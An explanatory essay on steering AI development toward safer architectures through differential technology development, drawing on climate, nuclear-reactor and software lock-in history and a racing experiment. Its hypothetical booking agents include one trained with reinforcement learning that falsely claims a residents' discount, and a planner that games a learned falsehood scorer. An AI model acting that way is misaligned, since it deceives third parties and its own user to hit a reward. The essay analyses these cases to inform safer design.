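# Differential Technology Development as a Way to Steer AI Towards Safer Designs

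## What differential technology development means for the design of AI

Differential technology development is the strategy of making technologies that reduce risk arrive before those that raise it, by speeding up the safer ones, slowing the dangerous ones, or both. Most of the people who developed the idea had whole fields in mind, such as vaccines and biological weapons, or solar panels and coal, but it also applies within a single field. Engineers can often build an AI system of a given ability in more than one way, and if some designs are safer than others, people who worry about AI have a reason to help those prevail.

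The differences that matter here are in architecture, broadly defined as how engineers wire a network, how they build a system from parts, and how much of the system's reasoning passes through text that a person can read.

### From nanotechnology to AI

The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, surveyed the ways in which humanity could die out or permanently lose most of its potential, and asked what could be done about them. He argued that in a world of many independent powers, somebody will probably develop a technology even if it is banned, provided it has large commercial potential and requires neither rare materials nor big factories. An imperfect ban is sometimes good enough, as with ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could wipe out humanity.

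Nick Bostrom thought people can still affect how fast technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. So he proposed slowing down the dangerous technologies and speeding up the beneficial ones, above all any that make other technologies less hazardous. In his view, defences against nanotechnology should be in place before many states have the weapons, and research on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors should stay ahead of research on biological weapons.

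Readers now may be surprised that Bostrom's passage listed superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than any human's, among the technologies worth having early, because it could help with the other dangers. He allowed one main exception. If it matters that superintelligence should come from uploading (copying a human brain into a computer) and not from AI, then nanotechnology might be worth having first, since it would make uploading much easier. The passage thus already included a choice between two routes to the same capability, and a hint of technology coupling, the tendency of progress on one technology to bring another along with it.

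In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024), a researcher at the Astera Institute, suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as risk-reducing. He wonders whether that label simply depends on what people are publicly worried about, which was nanotechnology around 2002 and is AI now.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made AI central to the discussion of differential technology development. He argues, in a passage quoted in Wen's *Differential technology development* (2024), that even where nobody can prevent a technology, it matters "when it is developed, by whom, and in what context". His argument draws on what he calls the technology completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific effort more or less stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology can provide. In the chapter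 *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that even if the conjecture is true, the order in which technologies arrive can make a very large difference. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and if they had come first, the New World might have escaped its great epidemics. The technology that arrives first also tends to attract investment and users, and to set the standards and regulations that apply to later ones.

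### Three kinds of safer technology

The idea got its first full academic treatment from Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*; Jacob Swett, Allan Dafoe and Sandberg were the other three authors. Their model is climate policy. Governments did not only regulate fossil fuels, they also brought low-emission technologies forward, and the five authors propose doing the same for risks from fields such as synthetic biology and AI. Earlier work on responsible innovation had mostly tried to improve one technology at a time. They ask instead how the technologies in a whole portfolio act on one another, and whether changing their relative timing would reduce a particular risk. (The peer-reviewed version, by Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, keeps the approach and changes the name.)

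A post introducing the paper, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, defines three kinds of risk-reducing technology, and Sandberg's chapter gives examples. A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology. With carbon capture, for example, a power station still burns fossil fuel but releases less carbon. A defensive technology lowers the risk without changing the dangerous technology. Sandberg's example is the seat belt, which doesn't change how a car drives, though it is arguably a modification to the car. Substitute technologies "achieve similar benefits to a risk-increasing technology while featuring less risk", as clean energy does when it replaces coal.

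By these definitions, a safer AI architecture is mainly a substitute, because its makers offer it in place of a riskier design, to the same customers and for the same work. A filter that stops an existing model from giving out weapon recipes is a safety technology, because it modifies the model. Better security on the computers that an AI system might break into is a defensive technology. The distinction between substitutes and safety technologies is not always clear. If a laboratory keeps its current design but decides to leave the model's reasoning in readable text, that looks as much like a modification as a replacement.

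The classification matters in practice because a substitute has to be good enough for people to switch to it, whereas carmakers can add a seat belt whatever engine the car has. The extra cost or lost performance of choosing the safer design is its safety tax, and if the tax is high, customers stay with what they have. Solar power began with a high safety tax. Its price per module then fell by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total ever shipped, according to Sandberg, and persistent support through the expensive years made that possible. Whether AI designs can follow a similar path depends on whether they meet the conditions that solar panels happened to meet.

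People have also applied the idea to AI without choosing between designs. Sandberg's own AI example is alignment, the work of giving a system goals compatible with human ones, which he wants to see advance faster than capability. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a policy of delaying advanced AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology while investing in safety research.

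Slowing all AI delays every design, which *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) notes gives people more time to reduce the harms. Steering AI design instead changes which kind of system people build in the time they have. It also differs from defensive acceleration, or def/acc, which *Beyond Defensive Technology* credits to Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. Def/acc speeds up technologies that protect people, but a safer AI architecture only has to be less dangerous than the system it replaces, even if it protects no one.

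### How a language model works

Most of the systems in question are language models, and most language models are transformers, a type of neural network.

A language model works on text that software has split into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model turns every token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of calculation stages called layers, often dozens of them. In a transformer, a layer typically adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list (so that the list for "it" can include what "it" refers to), and then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process, thousands of times for a long answer.

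During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, a little at a time, until the model predicts the next token in existing text well. Because nobody writes the layers' calculations by hand, engineers can have a complete copy of a model and still not know what the numbers in its middle layers mean.

A model can do only a limited amount of calculation in one pass through its layers. It can work around this limit by writing down intermediate steps. For example, it might write that the flight lands at 23:40 and the last train leaves at 23:15, so a hotel near the airport would help. Those tokens then feed into every later pass. This working text is called the chain of thought, and people can read it, which helps them understand what the system is doing. Designers can also let more of the work happen in the model's internal numbers, for instance through recurrent depth, which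 sends the information through the same layers several times before the model produces the next token. Reasoning that never becomes text is called latent reasoning.

Reinforcement learning is a training method that developers usually apply after a model has learned to predict text. The model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. If the score depends only on the result, training strengthens whatever behaviour produced it, including behaviour nobody anticipated. Developers can train the same architecture with or without reinforcement learning.

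An agent is an AI system that pursues goals by choosing and carrying out actions over many steps. Developers usually build one by wrapping a language model in an ordinary program. For example, the model writes a request to open a web page, the program opens the page and adds its contents to the model's input, and the model writes its next request. This repeats until the job is done or something stops it.

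### Two ways to book a trip

Suppose a woman has to be in Lisbon on Tuesday for a meeting and has £500 to spend. Two firms each sell her a booking program. The programs, Concierge and Clerk, use language models that are about equally skilled.

Concierge is a single agent that holds its user's card details and has access to her email and calendar. Its makers trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for completing bookings under budget, and it does most of its reasoning in internal numbers. She types one sentence and receives a confirmation two minutes later.

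Clerk books flights using separate components. A language model searches for flights and writes out its reasoning, but it cannot make payments. An ordinary program checks the dates and prices against the user's limits. The user then picks a flight from a short list, and a payment component charges her card for that booking only.

When all goes well, both products book her on the same plane. But suppose the cheapest fare is a discount for local residents that anyone can get by ticking a box, and she lives in Leeds and doesn't qualify. A system whose training rewarded cheap completed bookings might well tick the box. With Concierge, she could find out at the check-in desk. With Clerk, there is a fair chance that the written reasoning would mention the residents' discount, and she or an automatic check could catch it before the payment goes through. This assumes that the text reflects how the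 model really reached its choice, which may not be true.

Clerk has drawbacks too. She has to read the list, and the good fare may sell out while she is in a meeting. These drawbacks are a small example of the safety tax, and many customers would not accept them. A firm could also separate the features, by selling an agent that writes readable reasoning and still has her card, or one that reasons silently but can only make suggestions. So "the safer design" can mean several things, and it helps to ask each time which feature is supposed to provide the protection.

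### Five ways to influence which design prevails

If Clerk is safer but Concierge sells better, there are five ways to help Clerk: build it, fund it, publish or withhold research, persuade developers, and bind them by commitment or law. Sandbrink and colleagues mention several relevant tools, including government research funding, regulation, philanthropy and corporate responsibility.

Building a safer design is the most direct way to advance it. A working product disproves the claim that the design is impossible and shows how large the safety tax is. But building is expensive, and even if the product works, nobody may adopt the design.

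Funding lets people without the skills or staff to build something pay others to do it. Sandberg sees an advantage in this, because a worthwhile project needs only one funder to recognise its value to get started. Taking money away works less well. For example, after the United States barred federal funding in 1996 for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos, private donors and individual states kept embryonic stem cell research going.

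Published research can help a design spread to places the researchers never considered. In the 1960s Pyotr Ufimtsev worked in the Soviet Union on surfaces that do not reflect radar. The military censors saw no reason to keep his results secret, and American engineers translated his book and used it in developing a stealth bomber. A researcher who has found a way to make a riskier AI design work better might therefore prefer to keep it secret, but this only works if everyone else who finds it does the same. Sandberg connects this to the unilateralist's curse, in which the chance that at least one group misjudges a harmful step and takes it rises with the number of groups that could take it alone.

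Binding covers promises a company makes voluntarily and rules a government imposes. It can work before a technology is in use. In 1995 states agreed a protocol against lasers designed to blind people, and it came into force in 1998, before any army had used such weapons in battle. But none of the bans in Sandberg's survey was fully effective, and they worked better where few people wanted the technology, whereas many people want AI.

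The remaining option is persuasion, which is the main one available to most people. Only a few companies, the frontier laboratories, train the most capable models and decide on their architecture. An academic, a customer or a worried engineer elsewhere can build a small version of a safer system and argue for it, but can't make a laboratory use it. Having so few decision-makers makes persuasion more feasible. *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post, quotes a warning from Sandbrink and colleagues that making a technology safer may be difficult unless progress is "led by a single or a handful of coordinating actors". Frontier AI has a handful of leading actors, though it is less clear how far they coordinate.

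Persuasion also supports the other four, since someone has to convince a foundation before it funds a design and a legislature before it passes a law. Public opposition can even have some of the same effects as a law. Nielsen thinks it plausible that opposition to nuclear power stopped or long delayed certain kinds of reactor technology by making them too costly to develop, without a direct ban.

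The oldest case in Sandberg's chapter is that of Mo Zi's followers, who tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours during China's Warring States era and taught besieged cities how to defend themselves. They couldn't command the rulers, and a ruler who had agreed could always change his mind. Likewise, an AI company that accepts a safer design because of a good argument can drop it when a competitor pulls ahead, so people who persuade a laboratory have good reason to ask for a public commitment as well.

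## The case for steering AI design and the conditions it depends on

Anyone who thinks Clerk is safer than Concierge has a reason to want Clerk to win. That alone doesn't make it worth spending money or reputation on the outcome. The argument for steering AI design needs four premises:

1. Designs of similar ability carry different amounts of risk.
2. People can judge which design carries less risk early enough to act on it.
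3. The choice between the designs is still open.
4. Somebody's effort can shift that choice without doing more harm than good.

Each of these can be partly true. An advocate might be fairly sure which design is safer but doubt that any laboratory will listen, so it helps to consider how the doubts combine.

### How much a small push is worth

Let *p* be the probability that the safer design prevails. If it does, the chance of a catastrophe is *s*, and if the riskier design prevails, the chance is *r*. The overall risk is then *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *r*. Raising *p* a little moves some probability from the riskier future to the safer one, and the overall risk falls by the size of that shift times the difference between *r* and *s*. The effort may also add risk of its own, by helping the riskier design along (capability spillover) or by bringing all advanced AI forward. So:

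net reduction in risk = (change in the probability that the safer design prevails) × (expected difference in risk) − (risk added by spillover and acceleration)

The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose the riskier design carries a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and the safer one 10 per cent, and a campaign raises the chance that the safer design is used instead by 2 percentage points. The campaign then lowers the overall chance of catastrophe by 0.02 × 10, or 0.2, percentage points.

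If the advocate is only 70 per cent sure which design is safer, and the gap is 10 points either way, there is a 30 per cent chance that she is promoting the worse design. The expected difference is then 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points, and the gain falls by 60 per cent, to 0.08 points. If the campaign also adds 0.1 points of risk, an advocate who is certain still does some good, but one who is 70 per cent sure does slight harm.

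| Confidence in which design is safer | Expected difference in risk | Gain from a 2-point shift | Gain after 0.1 points of added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 points | 0.20 points | +0.10 points |
| 75% | 5 points | 0.10 points | 0 |
| 70% | 4 points | 0.08 points | −0.02 points |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −0.10 points |

On these assumptions, she needs to be more than 75 per cent sure which design is safer. With more influence she could be less sure. At 70 per cent confidence, a shift of more than 2.5 points would offset the added risk. But if her judgement of which design is safer is no better than chance, no amount of influence would offset it, and she would do better to learn more first or work on something else.

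### Telling early which design is safer

People have a poor record of predicting what an invention will do. Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, whether it would make war more terrible, and Maxim answered that it would make war impossible. Sandberg, who tells the story, adds that inventors have made the same false claim about many other weapons.

Well-informed people also disagree about technologies that already exist or are close, and Nielsen has found that each side tends to find its own answer obvious. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that no longer fears retaliation may be more willing to strike first. A brain-computer interface might help people keep up with AI, or it might give companies and governments some control over their minds. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who withholds it from the other side. In each example, the risk depends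 heavily on who has the technology and how they intend to use it. One could say the same of AI, since a careful company with a risky design might do less damage than a careless company with a safe one.

In most of these examples, though, the question is whether the world is better off with the technology. Comparing two designs for the same job is easier, because the owner and the purpose stay the same. A booking program without access to a payment card can't overspend, whoever owns it. Sandberg makes the related point that people often disagree about whether a technology is good, but less about what makes it safer.

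Sandberg also lists circumstances in which early judgement tends to work. One is when the risk comes from a defining feature of the technology. Physicists could tell that a nuclear weapon would be more destructive than a conventional one before anyone had built it, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Another is when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly, since people can then learn from the early versions. Language models partly fit this, and he thinks it was foreseeable that better ones would enable new kinds of scam.

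But he expects differential technology development to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are many and hard to predict, and AI is about as general-purpose as a technology can be. Another difficulty is the Collingridge dilemma: people seldom understand a technology when it is easiest to change. If advocates of a safer AI design wait for good evidence, they may find that everyone has already built around a less safe one.

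Yann LeCun and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disagree about a design that LeCun calls objective-driven AI. LeCun set it out in 2022, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. A language model produces its answer token by token, and nothing in that process guarantees that the whole answer meets a goal. An objective-driven system would use a world model to predict the outcomes of possible actions and a cost function to score how bad each outcome would be. It would then search for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost and carry it out. Failing at the task would add to the cost, and so would breaking guardrails, such as a rule against hurting anyone. LeCun argues that such a system is controllable by construction, because it can act only by minimising costs that its engineers have chosen.

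Byrnes replied in 2023 that the cost function leaves the alignment problem unsolved. In LeCun's plan, engineers fix one part of the cost in advance, and another part learns to predict future costs from experience. Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write the fixed part so that a very capable system ends up caring about people. Humans have inborn social drives that have roughly this effect, but neuroscientists can't yet describe them well enough for a programmer to copy them. The learned part may also mispredict costs in situations unlike those it learned from.

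Suppose the booking program in the Lisbon example has a guardrail against making false statements, such as a false claim to the residents' discount. To measure falsehood, its engineers train a component to score statements. A planner that searches through thousands of ways to get a cheap fare will tend to find any false statement to which the component gives a low falsehood score. A plan that uses such a statement satisfies the cost function perfectly but still cheats the airline.

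LeCun has since left Meta and co-founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence. In 2026 the company described its aim in much the same terms, as building systems that predict the consequences of their actions and plan within safety guardrails. This description explains where the controls would go, but not what to write in them, which is what Byrnes had asked.

LeCun may well be right that an explicit cost function is easier to inspect and change than learned behaviour spread across billions of numbers. Whether this makes the whole system safer depends on how much of the danger comes from engineers being unable to specify a goal rather than unable to make the system follow it. Somebody undecided between the two men might put 70 per cent on LeCun's design being safer. Even that could be too generous an input to the formula, because a system built to plan well might do more damage if its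 goals were wrong, making the possible loss larger than the possible gain. If the design is 10 points safer when LeCun is right and 15 points riskier when he is wrong, the expected difference is 2.5 points, and the gain from a 2-point shift is 0.05 points.

### Whether the choice is still open

Steering would be pointless if economics and physics had already determined what people will build, even if everyone agreed which design was safer. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that they have, on behalf of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. It applies this argument to the choice between tools that assist workers and autonomous agents that replace them, and concludes that the agents are inevitable because they will be so much more useful. A better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room, whereas a thousand robots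 can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

They conclude from history that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides, and that a ban can only delay them. Their evidence is that inventors, and even whole societies, often reach the same ideas independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886 on opposite sides of the Atlantic, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, currency, cities laid out on grids and a bureaucracy, although their civilisation had developed separately from Europe's for over 10,000 years.

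In a reply published with the Cosmos Institute, Workshop Labs co-founder Luke Drago reads the essay as telling people that they can't beat Mechanize and so might as well join it. The essay's last line invites readers to apply for engineering jobs. Its authors have an interest in the conclusion, though that doesn't make them wrong.

However, the examples are much stronger evidence for convergence on broad capabilities than for convergence on designs. Barnett and colleagues mention that early writers used whatever material they had to hand, such as clay in Mesopotamia and bamboo in China, but treat these as local details. That level of detail matters for steering AI design, because two systems with the same abilities can differ in whether anyone can read their reasoning. *No True Scotland*, an essay that collects cases of surprising technological divergence in premodern societies, concludes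 more generally that technology has more viable paths than people naively assume. It also takes seriously the worry that premodern cases may be a poor guide to modern technology, where competitors can copy each other within months.

Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the 2022 paper on differential technology development, argued in 2015 that technological determinists and their opponents can both be right, because they tend to look at different scales. Up close, historians see inventors, firms and governments making choices that could have gone otherwise. Over long periods and across many societies, choices that weaken a group tend to disappear, because economic and military rivals outcompete that group. On this account, competition makes technological change look predetermined, and it should leave the most freedom where the options are about equally competitive.

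Barnett and colleagues make a very similar point about nuclear power, which looks like a counterexample to their view. They answer that people can easily hold a technology back when a substitute does nearly the same job at a similar price. Countries could turn away from reactors because they still had coal, gas and dams. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread.

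This is a large concession, since a safer AI design is meant to be that kind of substitute, and by Mechanize's own reasoning people can choose it if its safety tax is small. Their argument is strong if the tax is large, and it applies most to designs that get their safety from keeping a person involved, like Clerk, whose user has to read a list before anything happens. An agent that worked alone but wrote out its reasoning would save nearly as much labour as one that worked alone without writing it out, so economic pressure against it should be weaker. How much weaker has to be measured, and researchers have measured the tax for a few kinds of interpretable language model.

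Delay also matters more than Barnett and colleagues suggest, because it can change the order in which technologies arrive. It might be enough for laboratories to use the safer design only until someone knows how to control the riskier one. A head start can also become a lasting lead through lock-in, as happened with nuclear reactors and some software. Technologies don't always arrive as soon as they become possible. Sandberg points to "sleeping beauties", technologies such as semaphore that people knew about long before anyone made the effort to develop them. Inventors can combine parts in far more ways than they could ever try, so someone always has to choose which combinations to explore.

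Governments can also restrict access to computing hardware, though this is a crude way to steer AI design. According to Sandberg, bans work better when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, as frontier AI does. Nielsen describes how the United States used a bottleneck in the supply of chips. ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and in 2018 American officials pressed it to restrict sales to China. But a data centre looks the same from outside whichever architecture it runs, so a government could limit a laboratory's computing power without knowing whether the laboratory had switched to a riskier design.

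### An experiment on racing

If competition closes off choices, it matters how people behave when a rival can overtake them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put paid volunteers in a simplified version of that situation.

Of 471 people recruited online, 340 finished the experiment. Each participant played a company racing one rival to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the player who chose Unsafe got 2.4 units and the other got 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player ahead at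 the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

A player who won or tied could suffer a setback at the end of the race and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Under these rules, both players do well if both hold back, but each has a strong reason to get half a step ahead. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, with the maximum risk at 90 per cent, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each, and two who always choose Unsafe can expect fewer than 7. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once, against someone who always chooses Safe, wins the race with only a 10 per cent chance of a setback and can expect about 99 units, while the loser gets fewer than 9.

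Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but from the second round on participants chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time in both groups. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict how they played, but it did not. After seeing how the first participants behaved, the researchers added a group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, which chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. People therefore did respond to danger, but not to the difference between a 60 per cent risk and a 90 per cent one.

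The more interesting findings come from analyses the researchers devised after their predictions failed. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was whether the rival had just made one. In a regression that also included the player's own last move and position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the model left out the player's opening move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates point slightly towards more Unsafe choices by those ahead. Even the finding about copying a rival became less certain (p = 0.057) in the type of model the researchers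 had originally planned, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout.

The experiment also had no condition without a rival, so we can't tell how much of the risk-taking came from competition. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this, and say that their regressions describe associations, not causes. The stakes were a couple of pounds, and participants risked only their own winnings. A company that builds dangerous AI puts other people at risk too, which might make it more willing to gamble, although it also has to consider regulators and its reputation.

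The exact numbers deserve little weight, but if laboratories behave at all like these players, persuading one to accept a slower design won't achieve much while its rivals keep faster ones, because it will be tempted to switch back. The tendency to copy could also help. Players were more likely to move to Safe after a rival had done so, which suggests that a visible commitment by one laboratory could make restraint easier for the next. Advocates have a better chance of achieving lasting change if they get several laboratories to commit together than if they persuade a single chief executive.

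### How steering could do harm

Campaigning against a design means explaining why people would want to use it. Anyone warning about Concierge has to mention that it books a trip in two minutes without making the user look through a list. A developer who had not thought of building such a system might then try it.

How much this matters depends on the audience. Suppose, for illustration, that each laboratory that seriously considers a dangerous design has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe enough. If three laboratories decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 14 per cent. A campaign that led seven more to consider the design would raise that chance to about 40 per cent, which is another instance of the unilateralist's curse. A public warning that a rival is about to gain an advantage might also provoke the race its author fears.

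The usual reply is that the laboratories already know the broad attractions of a faster or more autonomous system, since their researchers read the same papers as everyone else. Competitors usually lack the engineering detail that makes the design work, and a campaigner can leave that out. This reply seems right for designs that several companies are openly pursuing. It's less convincing for a design that most people have tried and given up on, because news that someone has made it work could be the most valuable detail. The dispute over OpenAI's Astra raised a version of this problem. Advocates can also avoid some of the problem by promoting the safer design instead of attacking the other one. Sandberg thinks this is easier politically, since new money for a field creates excitement, while a threat to cut funding creates opponents.

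False confidence is a less obvious danger but may be more serious. People who believe a design is safe may supervise it less or give it more important work. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that stop anyone without a code from using them. Sandberg notes that the military resented the locks and was slow to adopt them, and that officers may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros. Anyone relying on the locks would then have thought the weapons were more secure than they were.

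The formula treats the safer design's risk as fixed, which makes it easy to underestimate the effect of users becoming less careful. Even a small loss of care can outweigh the entire benefit of a successful campaign. Suppose the campaign raises the safer design's chance of prevailing from 30 to 32 per cent. If the safer design carries a 10 per cent risk and the alternative 20 per cent, this lowers the overall risk by 0.2 points, as before. But suppose the campaign's assurances also make users a little careless, and the safer design's risk rises to 11 per cent. The extra point applies in all 32 per cent of futures where the safer design prevails, including the 30 per cent where it would have prevailed anyway. This adds 0.32 points to the overall risk, so the campaign causes a net increase of 0.12 points.

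The best protection against this is to be specific. People can test the claim that "Clerk can't make a payment without approval", and it gives a user no reason to think that Clerk's advice is honest. If she reads that "Clerk is safe", she may stop reading the list. Sandberg's conditions for a successful technological fix also support being specific. He wants the fix to act directly on the cause of the problem, and its effects to be measurable by criteria that people don't dispute. An advocate who has built a career on one design is unlikely to be the first to notice that it is no longer the safer one, which is a reason to adopt Nielsen's proposal that independent people periodically reassess whether a technology still counts as risk-reducing.

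A remaining objection is that some safeguards can only be developed after the danger appears. Engineers learned to make cars safer by watching them crash. Similarly, researchers may need to study a system that reasons without words to learn how to detect deception in one. If laboratories avoid the riskier design, nobody learns how to control it, and everyone is less prepared if a less careful developer builds it later. Slowing a technology could therefore become harmful once it exists, even if slowing it was wise before then.

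Some defences, however, can be developed before the threat exists. Cryptographers are already developing codes to withstand quantum computers, although nobody has yet built one powerful enough to break today's encryption, because they know in some detail what such a machine could compute. Nobody has a comparable description of what a future AI system will do, so the objection is stronger for AI than for encryption. But researchers can study a design without releasing it to millions of people. A laboratory can train a small model that reasons in its internal numbers and let outside researchers examine it, while continuing to sell the model whose reasoning people can read.

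This compromise also has a drawback, because research on a small model may uncover improvements that make the riskier design more attractive, which is the spillover in the formula's last term. Whether to run the experiment depends on how likely somebody is to build the riskier system anyway. If that is nearly certain, the knowledge is probably worth having early. But if the laboratories have mostly lost interest in the design, the experiment could revive that interest, and it may be better not to run it.

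## How nuclear power and software chose between safer and riskier designs

Once enough people have invested in one design, a better one may be unable to displace it. Economists call this lock-in. It helps explain why most nuclear power stations use a type of reactor that some engineers considered second best, and why programmers kept using languages they knew were dangerous. That type of reactor is still the most common, but programmers are now moving to safer languages.

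### How an early lead becomes permanent

Many technologies improve as more people use them, because manufacturers learn from experience and mechanics learn to make repairs. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models competition between two such technologies. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Half initially prefer one technology and half prefer the other. Each buys whichever is worth more to them at the time and keeps it.

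Suppose firms are replacing their horses with either steam or petrol vans. The numbers here are invented.

| | Value of a steam van | Value of a petrol van |
|---|---|---|
| To a city firm | £15, plus £3 for each steam van already sold | £10, plus £2 for each petrol van already sold |
| To a country firm | £10, plus £3 for each steam van already sold | £15, plus £2 for each petrol van already sold |

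If the first three buyers happen to be country firms, they all choose petrol. A petrol van is then worth £16 to a city firm, against £15 for steam, so the next city firm buys petrol too. That makes petrol more attractive, and nobody buys a steam van again. After 100 sales, a petrol van is worth £210 to a city firm. If those 100 buyers had all chosen steam, a steam van would be worth £315 to the same firm, and country firms would be better off as well. With these numbers, the worse technology wins about 27 per cent of the time, although every buyer makes a sensible choice.

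The example also shows why timing matters for steering the outcome. Right after the third sale, a £2 subsidy for steam would be enough to persuade the next city firm to choose it. After 100 sales, the subsidy would have to be more than £195. Arthur concluded that once a market has locked in, small subsidies have no effect, but a large enough one displaces the dominant technology completely.

He thought something like this might have happened with real cars. Petrol cars pulled ahead in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol models appeared that were temporarily better than steam cars. In 1970 a NASA study concluded that engineers could build a steam car that weighed about as much as a conventional one and cost no more to fuel.

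Liebowitz and Margolis (1995) argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that markets get stuck with a worse product, with no remedy, only under restrictive assumptions that are unlikely to hold in practice. One assumption in Arthur's (1989) *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* is that nobody owns either technology. If a company held the patents on steam vans, it could sell the first few hundred at a loss and recover the money later. But Arthur also found that foresight can make lock-in worse, since buyers who expect a technology to win have a reason to choose it now.

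The objection is weaker when the losing technology's advantage is safety. A company can charge its customers for a van that is cheaper to run, but it can't easily charge everyone else on the road for a lower chance of an explosion, so it has less reason to accept early losses on a safer van.

### Why most reactors use ordinary water

A nuclear reactor needs a coolant to carry away its heat. Most designs also need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons to keep the chain reaction going. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. Other designs use heavy water (whose hydrogen atoms have an extra neutron), graphite with a gas coolant, or liquid sodium with no moderator. In the early 1950s, it was unclear which design would be best for generating electricity.

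Light-water reactors now make up more than four-fifths of the world's power reactors. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, uses this history to illustrate Arthur's theory, and traces the outcome largely to the US Navy, which adopted light water early and developed it heavily. Admiral Hyman Rickover wanted a compact reactor for submarines, and the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea with a light-water one in January 1955. The Navy also tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in the *Seawolf*, but replaced it with a water-cooled one after the steam system leaked. Sodium reacts violently with water, which matters much more on a submarine than in a civilian power plant.

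When the American government wanted a civilian power station quickly, Rickover's team already had a design. The station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, started up in 1957 with a reactor developed from plans for an aircraft carrier. Westinghouse, which built it, had also built the reactor for the *Nautilus*. In the mid-1960s Westinghouse and General Electric sold about a dozen light-water plants at fixed prices and lost a great deal of money on them, roughly as the owner of the steam-van patents would do. The sales gave both companies experience and a reputation for cheap plants, and other utilities then ordered plants on ordinary terms.

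The US government supported nuclear power by funding research and by limiting what a reactor's owner would have to pay after an accident. Research by the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of American nuclear technology, took about 20 per cent of all federal research spending just after the Second World War and about 10 per cent by the early 1960s, according to the US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017). On average, power reactors accounted for around 40 per cent of the agency's research. The department considers the value of the liability limit highly uncertain, but estimates that by 2005 it was worth at least as much as everything the commission had spent on civilian reactor research between 1954 and 1972. The limit applied to any type of reactor, but it mostly helped light-water reactors because utilities were buying those.

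Light water had another advantage that had little to do with its merits. It needs enriched uranium, and the United States already had enrichment plants, which it had built to make bombs. Countries without them had a reason to choose designs that run on natural uranium. Britain and France began with gas-cooled graphite reactors and Canada with heavy water. France switched to light water in 1969, but Canada never switched, which suggests that a determined government could keep a rival design in use, at least in its home market.

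### Whether the other reactors were safer

Cowan reports that people considered light water inferior to other technologies, a broader claim than that it was more dangerous. *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018), a blog post, goes further and asserts that light water blocked designs that were both safer and cheaper. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* also says that the industry's dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor, even after severe accidents.

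The best argument for this view is that some alternatives to the conventional light-water reactor are easier to cool after shutdown. Fuel keeps giving off heat for days after the chain reaction stops, and a light-water reactor needs pumps to remove it. At Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011, the cooling failed and fuel melted. But in 1986, engineers in Idaho switched off the coolant pumps of a small sodium-cooled reactor running at full power, with its automatic shutdown disabled, and the reactor cooled itself without damage.

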